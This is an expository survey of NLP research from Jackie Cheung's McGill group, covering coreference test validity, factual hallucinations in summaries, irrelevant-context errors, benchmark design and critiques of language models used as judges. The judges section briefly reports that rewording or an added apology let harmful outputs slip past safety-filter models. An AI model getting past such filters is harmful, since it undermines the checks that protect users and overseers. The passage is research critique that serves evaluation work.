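Ian Porada studied what such tests do show in his McGill thesis, which Cheung supervised. The thesis grew out of the collaboration with Emami, Trischler and Suleman, and Porada credits Olteanu with connecting it to measurement theory. In the social sciences, a test is valid to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) argues that the design of coreference tests often limits what researchers can conclude from them. He also argues that language models score well on standard tests but do poorly when the conditions change slightly.

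One sign that a test is valid is that other tests of the same ability give similar results. Porada compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model given 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a program trained specifically for coreference. He used 11 collections of pronoun problems, six from ordinary text and five in the Winograd style. Llama did better on four of the five Winograd-style collections, but Maverick generally did better on ordinary text. If Winograd problems were simply harder, the same model should have done better on both kinds. The table shows the accuracy on three of the collections.

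| Collection | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoGUM (ordinary text) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| PreCo (ordinary text) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Original Winograd problems | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The combination used Maverick's answer when the pronoun seemed to refer to something the text mentioned at least three times, and Llama's answer otherwise. It matched or beat both systems on all three, which suggests that the two systems were good at different kinds of problem.

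Tests can also disagree because their makers define coreference differently. In "I will always be his little girl", the annotators of the PreCo collection count *I* and *his little girl* as coreferring, while those of OntoNotes, the standard collection, do not. Porada trained the same program, LingMess, on each collection and tested both versions on PreCo. On expressions of this kind, the version trained on OntoNotes had an F1 of 0.8%, and the one trained on PreCo had 63.7%. The first version scored low because it had learned a different definition, but a researcher who saw only the score might conclude that the program could not cope with new text. Four types of expression that the collections treat differently make up 34% of the coreferring expressions in PreCo's test set.

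Porada also questioned how much coreference programs had improved. On OntoNotes, the published score of LingMess, from 2023, was 4.5 points higher than that of C2F, a design from 2018, but LingMess used a newer language model. When Porada and his fellow student Xiyuan Zou rebuilt both programs with the same large language model and tuned them in the same way, the gap shrank to 0.5 points, and C2F did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The newer design did have some advantage with a smaller language model, where LingMess still led by 2.2 points.

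The last experiments avoided disputes about definitions by testing whether models could judge which events are plausible, a skill that pronoun problems often require. A model that rates "a person breathes" as plausible should rate "a dentist breathes" as plausible too. The models often rated the first as highly plausible and the second as implausible, even when Porada gave them information about which words name kinds of other things. He had published this work in 2021, using models based on RoBERTa, while the main language model in his pronoun tests dates from 2024. The inconsistency is therefore well documented for older models, but these experiments don't show whether current ones share it.

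## Students and research at McGill

McGill University's biography of Cheung mentions best paper awards from ACL and COLING, two of the main conferences in natural language processing. The ACL award was for a paper on words such as *again*. ACL 2018's *Best Papers* (2018) lists it among the conference's three best long papers. Jad Kabbara, one of Cheung's doctoral students, contributed equally to the paper with Andre Cianflone and Yulan Feng.

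### Predicting words like *again*

"John is going to the restaurant again" makes sense only if John has been there before. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. It remains when the sentence is negated, since "John is not going to the restaurant again" also implies an earlier visit. A summarization program could write more readable text if it could determine where *again* fits, but it would have to detect similar events that may be several sentences apart.

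In *Let's do it "again"*, Cianflone, Feng and colleagues (2018) tested whether a program could detect if *too*, *again*, *also*, *still* or *yet* had been deleted from a passage. They took newspaper passages containing one of these words, deleted it, and marked the word it had modified, usually a verb. For comparison, they collected passages in which the same verbs appeared without any of the five words. Because both groups contained the same verbs, the program could not succeed just by learning which verbs tend to go with *again*.

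Their model reads the passage in both directions with an LSTM, a neural network that takes in one word at a time and carries information along. This gives each word t a vector hₜ that reflects its context. The usual method represents the passage by the plain average of these vectors. Cianflone and colleagues instead compared every pair of words by multiplying their vectors, and used the results to calculate a weight αₜ for each word. The model then represents the passage as

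c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ.

Two mentions of John, or of restaurants, can therefore increase each other's weight. This is a form of attention, a group of methods that let a network weigh some words more heavily than others. The weights come from vectors the network already has, so this method adds no parameters to learn.

The table gives the percentage of right answers when the programs also had part-of-speech labels. Gigaword is a large news collection.

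| Test | Always answering "yes" | LSTM with plain average | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, all five words | 51.7 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Gigaword, all five words | 50.2 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Gigaword, *also* | 50.3 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Gigaword, *still* | 50.3 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Gigaword, *again* | 50.3 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Gigaword, *too* | 65.1 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| Gigaword, *yet* | 50.2 | 59.1 | 57.7 |

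Attention made little difference. Its largest lead, on the Wall Street Journal, was about nine passages out of 482, and on *again* it did slightly worse than the plain average. Cianflone and colleagues counted their model as the best in 10 of 14 comparisons, which covered tests with and without part-of-speech labels. But by their published figures it was best in only nine, because logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 58.6% on *yet* without the labels, while their model scored 56.7%. The combined Gigaword result is puzzling too, because the model scored barely above 60% overall even though more than half of the test passages were for *also*, on which it did well separately.

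Some of the model's mistakes were reasonable. One passage read that many affluent people "place personal success and money above family", and the model wrongly predicted that a word was missing. As the researchers pointed out, "still place" would have been natural. The original text shows only what one writer chose, so even a person who understood every passage could not score 100%. The paper's lasting contribution was probably the task and the data more than the model.

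Kabbara and Cheung later tested newer models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2022), they altered existing test items on presupposition and found that the models seemed to rely on particular words and sentence structures, with little sign of pragmatic reasoning. This short paper, presented at COLING 2022, is probably the one that won the COLING award. In a follow-up, *Investigating the Effect of Pre-finetuning BERT Models on NLI Involving Presuppositions*, they proposed first training the models on related tasks, drawing on a connection between presupposition, discourse and sarcasm.

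### Hallucinations that are true

Cheung's thesis had shown that people often put things in a summary that the source articles do not contain. When neural summarizers did the same, researchers called it hallucination and generally tried to eliminate it. Meng Cao and Yue Dong, two more of Cheung's doctoral students, worked with him on correcting factual errors in summaries. They trained a program on artificial errors they had created, and found in 2020 that these were very different from the errors summarizers made.

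Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) then examined real hallucinations and argued, in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, that some of them are useful. In one example, a BBC article about asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", but the summarizer BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and they help a reader who does not know who he is. Cao and colleagues called this a factual hallucination. A non-factual hallucination, such as a wrong name for a café, is neither inferable from the source nor true.

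To find out how common each kind was, two of the researchers and three graduate students checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 BART summaries. If an entity did not follow from the article, they looked it up on the web.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.5% |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.8% |
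| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

The annotators agreed well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Cao and colleagues concluded that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual, but the share falls to 48% if the last row is counted as hallucination. The annotators labelled an entity non-factual if they could find nothing about it online, so a few of those may have been true.

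Telling the two kinds apart automatically is difficult, because neither appears in the source. The method relies on two probabilities. Let e be an entity, c the rest of the summary and S the source article. Then

prior(e) = P(e | c) and posterior(e) = P(e | c, S).

One language model predicts the missing entity from the summary alone, and another uses the article as well. The article should not make a wrong entity much more likely, but it may give strong clues to a correct one even without naming it, as an article about EU asylum quotas does for Juncker's title. To classify a new entity, the program finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar probabilities and uses their labels. It also takes into account whether the entity appears in the article.

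This classifier correctly judged whether an entity was factual 91.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% for checking whether the entity appeared in the article and 84.5% for an earlier method based on the same two probabilities. But about 85% of the labelled entities were factual, so always answering "factual" would have done about as well as the earlier method. In a harder test with three possible labels, the classifier found only 56% of the non-factual hallucinations.

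Cao and colleagues then used the classifier to train a summarizer, penalizing it for entities the classifier labeled non-factual. With the milder penalty, the share of factual entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the summaries still contained plenty of wording that was not in the source. However, this improvement was measured with the same classifier, and two independent measures of faithfulness to the source rose less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

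To find out where the factual hallucinations came from, the researchers also replaced the second language model with one trained on a different news collection. The new model gave many of them a very low probability, so much of the knowledge came from the BBC articles and summaries used in training. Such a detector would presumably do worse on people and events that its training collection does not cover.

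Many researchers have since come to use *hallucination* more narrowly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would exclude Juncker's title. The two definitions suit different purposes. A chatbot often has no source text to be faithful to, so truth is the obvious standard. But in a summary of a medical record, for example, even a true addition could mislead a reader who assumes it came from the record.

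Another of Cheung's projects traced hallucination to how language models learn. In training, a model usually continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output, including any errors. Kushal Arora, Cheung and two colleagues found that errors therefore accumulate and make the text worse, according to the abstract on Mila's profile of Cheung. They also examined why perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, does not reveal this accumulation.

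### How irrelevant context changes an answer

Summarizers can add knowledge from training to the text they summarize, but language models do not always combine the two well. Akshatha Arodi, Martin Pömsl and colleagues built a set of coreference problems called KITMUS, some of which required made-up facts that the models received only during the test. Even the best models had trouble using these facts reliably.

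Ziling Cheng, a master's student of Cheung's, studied how irrelevant text affects language models' answers. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The original language of A Secret was". Llama-3 completed this one with "French", but switched to "Japanese" when the text "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" came first.

Cheng and colleagues proposed that in such errors the model correctly identifies the class of answer the question calls for, in this case a language, but then combines it with a feature of the irrelevant sentence, such as Honda's home country. Similarly, when the model was asked for the original language of *A Hunting Accident*, a sentence about Amilcare Ponchielli and opera changed its answer from English to Italian, and one about a Toyota changed it to Japanese.

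They tested the idea on Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia, using about 27,600 questions of 39 types. Combining each question with thousands of unrelated sentences gave 106 million prompts. The effect on accuracy was small, with Llama-3's falling from 47.2% to 43.1%. But 38.3% of Llama-3's answers changed. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this, since many went from one wrong answer to another.

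The researchers then examined 500 candidate answers that were among a model's three most likely with the irrelevant sentence but not among its ten most likely without it. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used a recognizable feature of the irrelevant sentence, and 71.0% did both. The 71% figure applies only to candidates that the context had clearly affected. For nearly half of the prompts to Llama-3 and Mistral, the irrelevant sentence brought no new candidate into the top three.

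Experiments on the models' internal computations supported the explanation. Earlier layers represented the general class, such as languages, and later layers narrowed it down to a particular answer. Two competing sets of connections influenced that choice, one drawing on the question and the other on the added sentence. The researchers could change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French" by disabling key parts of the second set.

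The paper's title responds to the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues used in 2021 for systems that piece together language from statistical patterns without understanding it. Cheng and colleagues argued that the comparison to a parrot is not quite right, because the models generalize with abstract categories, though unreliably. They did not claim that the models understand language. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and were base versions, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so current assistants may be less easily distracted.

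### Asking what a benchmark measures

Porada's work on coreference showed how a test can measure something other than what its makers intended. Yu Lu Liu, another of Cheung's master's students, worked on how researchers can prevent this when they design a benchmark. Liu and Cheung collaborated with Su Lin Blodgett, Q. Vera Liao and Alexandra Olteanu of Microsoft Research Montréal, and with Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University. Cheung was a consulting researcher at the Montréal laboratory by June 2024, according to their paper's acknowledgements.

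Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted a method from educational testing. An exam gives teachers evidence about something that they cannot observe directly, such as reading comprehension, and a benchmark does the same for a language model's abilities. Its designers should therefore begin by saying who will use the results and for what. They then have five groups of decisions to make:

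1. **Capability:** what the benchmark measures, and why this matters for the intended use.
2. **Content:** which test items could provide evidence of that capability. Blodgett had earlier found that some items in tests for harmful stereotypes were simply true statements, so a model that preferred them was not necessarily biased.
3. **Adaptation:** how to instruct or train each model for the test. Some models do badly with a particular prompt format even if they have the ability in question.
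4. **Assembly:** which of the available items to use, and whether they provide enough evidence.
5. **Evidence:** how to score each answer and combine the scores.

For each group, designers have to describe what they chose, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. If a benchmark uses 1,000 items, for example, the designers should report that number, explain why it is enough and, ideally, show that a different selection of items would give similar results.

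Liu and colleagues applied these questions to three benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions from real users, SuperGLUE combines eight existing data sets to test general language understanding, and HELM covers a wide range of tasks and measures. The benchmarks' creators usually described their choices but often did not justify them, and they rarely gathered evidence that the scores were valid.

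SuperGLUE, for instance, includes a test of causal reasoning without defining causal reasoning or explaining how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM connects the abilities it tests more clearly to practical usefulness, but it describes accuracy as an "umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metric", which defines an ability by how it is measured. HELM also reuses BoolQ to measure social bias, although BoolQ's questions were not written for this. One of HELM's measures counts words associated with different groups, such as the surname *Martinez* for Hispanic people, and treats equal numbers for every group as the ideal. Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why these groups, or equal numbers, were the right choice.

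These reasons for doubt do not show that any particular score is wrong. The researchers examined only three benchmarks and read only the papers that introduced them, so they may have missed explanations published elsewhere. They had not yet tested whether their questions lead to better benchmarks. They also acknowledged that answering the questions takes time and money, and that designers might treat them as a checklist.

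Cheung presented the framework in the public lecture he gave in Montreal that month. In the abstract, UQAM's *Benchmarking and Evaluation in NLP* (2024), he promised case studies in which careless use of common evaluation methods leads to invalid claims about what models can do. He listed two papers as references, Porada's comparison of old and new coreference programs and a review of responsible AI practices in summarization research by Liu, Cao, Blodgett, Olteanu, Trischler and Cheung. An earlier interview, McGill AI Podcast's *Jackie CK Cheung* (2022), was broader, covering the history of the field, common sense, summarization, the use of AI in practice, and advice for students who want to start doing research.

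### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask one language model to grade the output of another, for example by scoring a summary from 1 to 5 or choosing the better of two answers. In the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argued that the field had adopted these judges too quickly. They questioned four assumptions: that the judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they can be used on a large scale, and that they are cheap. Cheung's co-authors Khaoula Chehbouni and Golnoosh Farnadi are also at McGill and Mila, and Mohammed Haddou is at Statistics Canada.

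Researchers usually support the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues replied that the human scores may also be unsound, because researchers define criteria such as fluency inconsistently or not at all. The problem extends to judges tested on SummEval, a popular collection of rated summaries. Its human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored the fluency of each from 1 to 5, based on how well written and grammatical its sentences were. In one later study, the judge used a different definition and a scale of 1 to 3. In another, it used the same definition but sometimes scored from 1 to 100, and in a third it received no definition. These differences make a correlation with the SummEval ratings hard to interpret.

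Chehbouni and colleagues' complaint about the wording of a prompt in these studies is less fair. They criticized it for using *disfluency* to mean poor fluency because the word refers to a speech disorder, but Liu, Cheung and their colleagues had used "disfluent" in the prompt's sense a year earlier.

On capability, the paper cites experiments in which judges confused one criterion with another, preferred longer answers, or changed their verdict when the answers appeared in a different order. A judge's explanation of its score may also be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its verdict. The most serious examples concern safety filters, which are language models that companies use to stop chatbots from producing harmful content. In one study, small changes to the wording caused these filters to pass up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. In another, adding an apology could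 make unsafe text seem safe.

Developers also use judges on a large scale to produce training data. Judges tend to favour output from related models, so a model trained using one judge may get inflated scores from a similar one. Chehbouni and colleagues were particularly concerned about safety training. If it mostly changes a model's style, and the judge also responds mostly to style, scores can improve without the model becoming safer. They warned that the belief that alignment is superficial had encouraged developers to replace human feedback with cheaper automatic feedback.

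They accepted that automatic judges usually cost less than people, but compared them to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Researchers once praised Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable too, and later found declining data quality and exploitative pay. Automatic judges also use energy, and the workers they replace lose income. The paper does not reject these judges, but recommends evaluating each one for its particular task and purpose, developing shared standards, and no longer relying on companies to evaluate their own products. It also notes that judges could spare people from reading traumatic material.

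If the human ratings are unsound, they cannot show whether the judges are good or bad. The paper's argument about these ratings therefore supports the claim that researchers have not established the judges' validity, but not the stronger claim that the judges are invalid. The paper also uses its two main terms inconsistently. It says that systematic errors concern validity and random errors concern reliability, but then discusses a judge's preference for longer answers, a systematic error, under reliability.

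Two studies from 2026 pursue the same question with experiments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares eight judges from two families of models. It examines their agreement with people, their sensitivity to order and length, whether different judges make the same mistakes, and whether others can check the procedure. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* concludes that anyone choosing a judge needs separate evidence that its output is valid and that it is useful for the task. Both conclusions are close to the recommendation that researchers evaluate judges for a particular purpose, and neither study relies on a single correlation with human scores.

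### Former students and postdocs

Several of Cheung's former students have stayed in research. In March 2026, McGill NLP's *People* page listed Dong as an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, and Emami as an assistant professor at Brock University in Ontario. Kabbara was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Malik Altakrori, whose doctorate Cheung supervised jointly with Benjamin Fung, was a postdoctoral researcher at IBM. He had studied how to identify authors by their writing style and how to disguise that style. Andrei Mircea, a former master's student, had moved to the Université de Montréal for a Ph.D.

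Rahul Aralikatte, who worked on summarization and on languages with little training data, was listed as a former postdoc, with no new employer given. Ines Arous and Ori Ernst were still listed as current postdocs, and Cao and Cheng as current students. Some of these entries may be out of date, since the list still had Porada as a doctoral student after his 2025 thesis.
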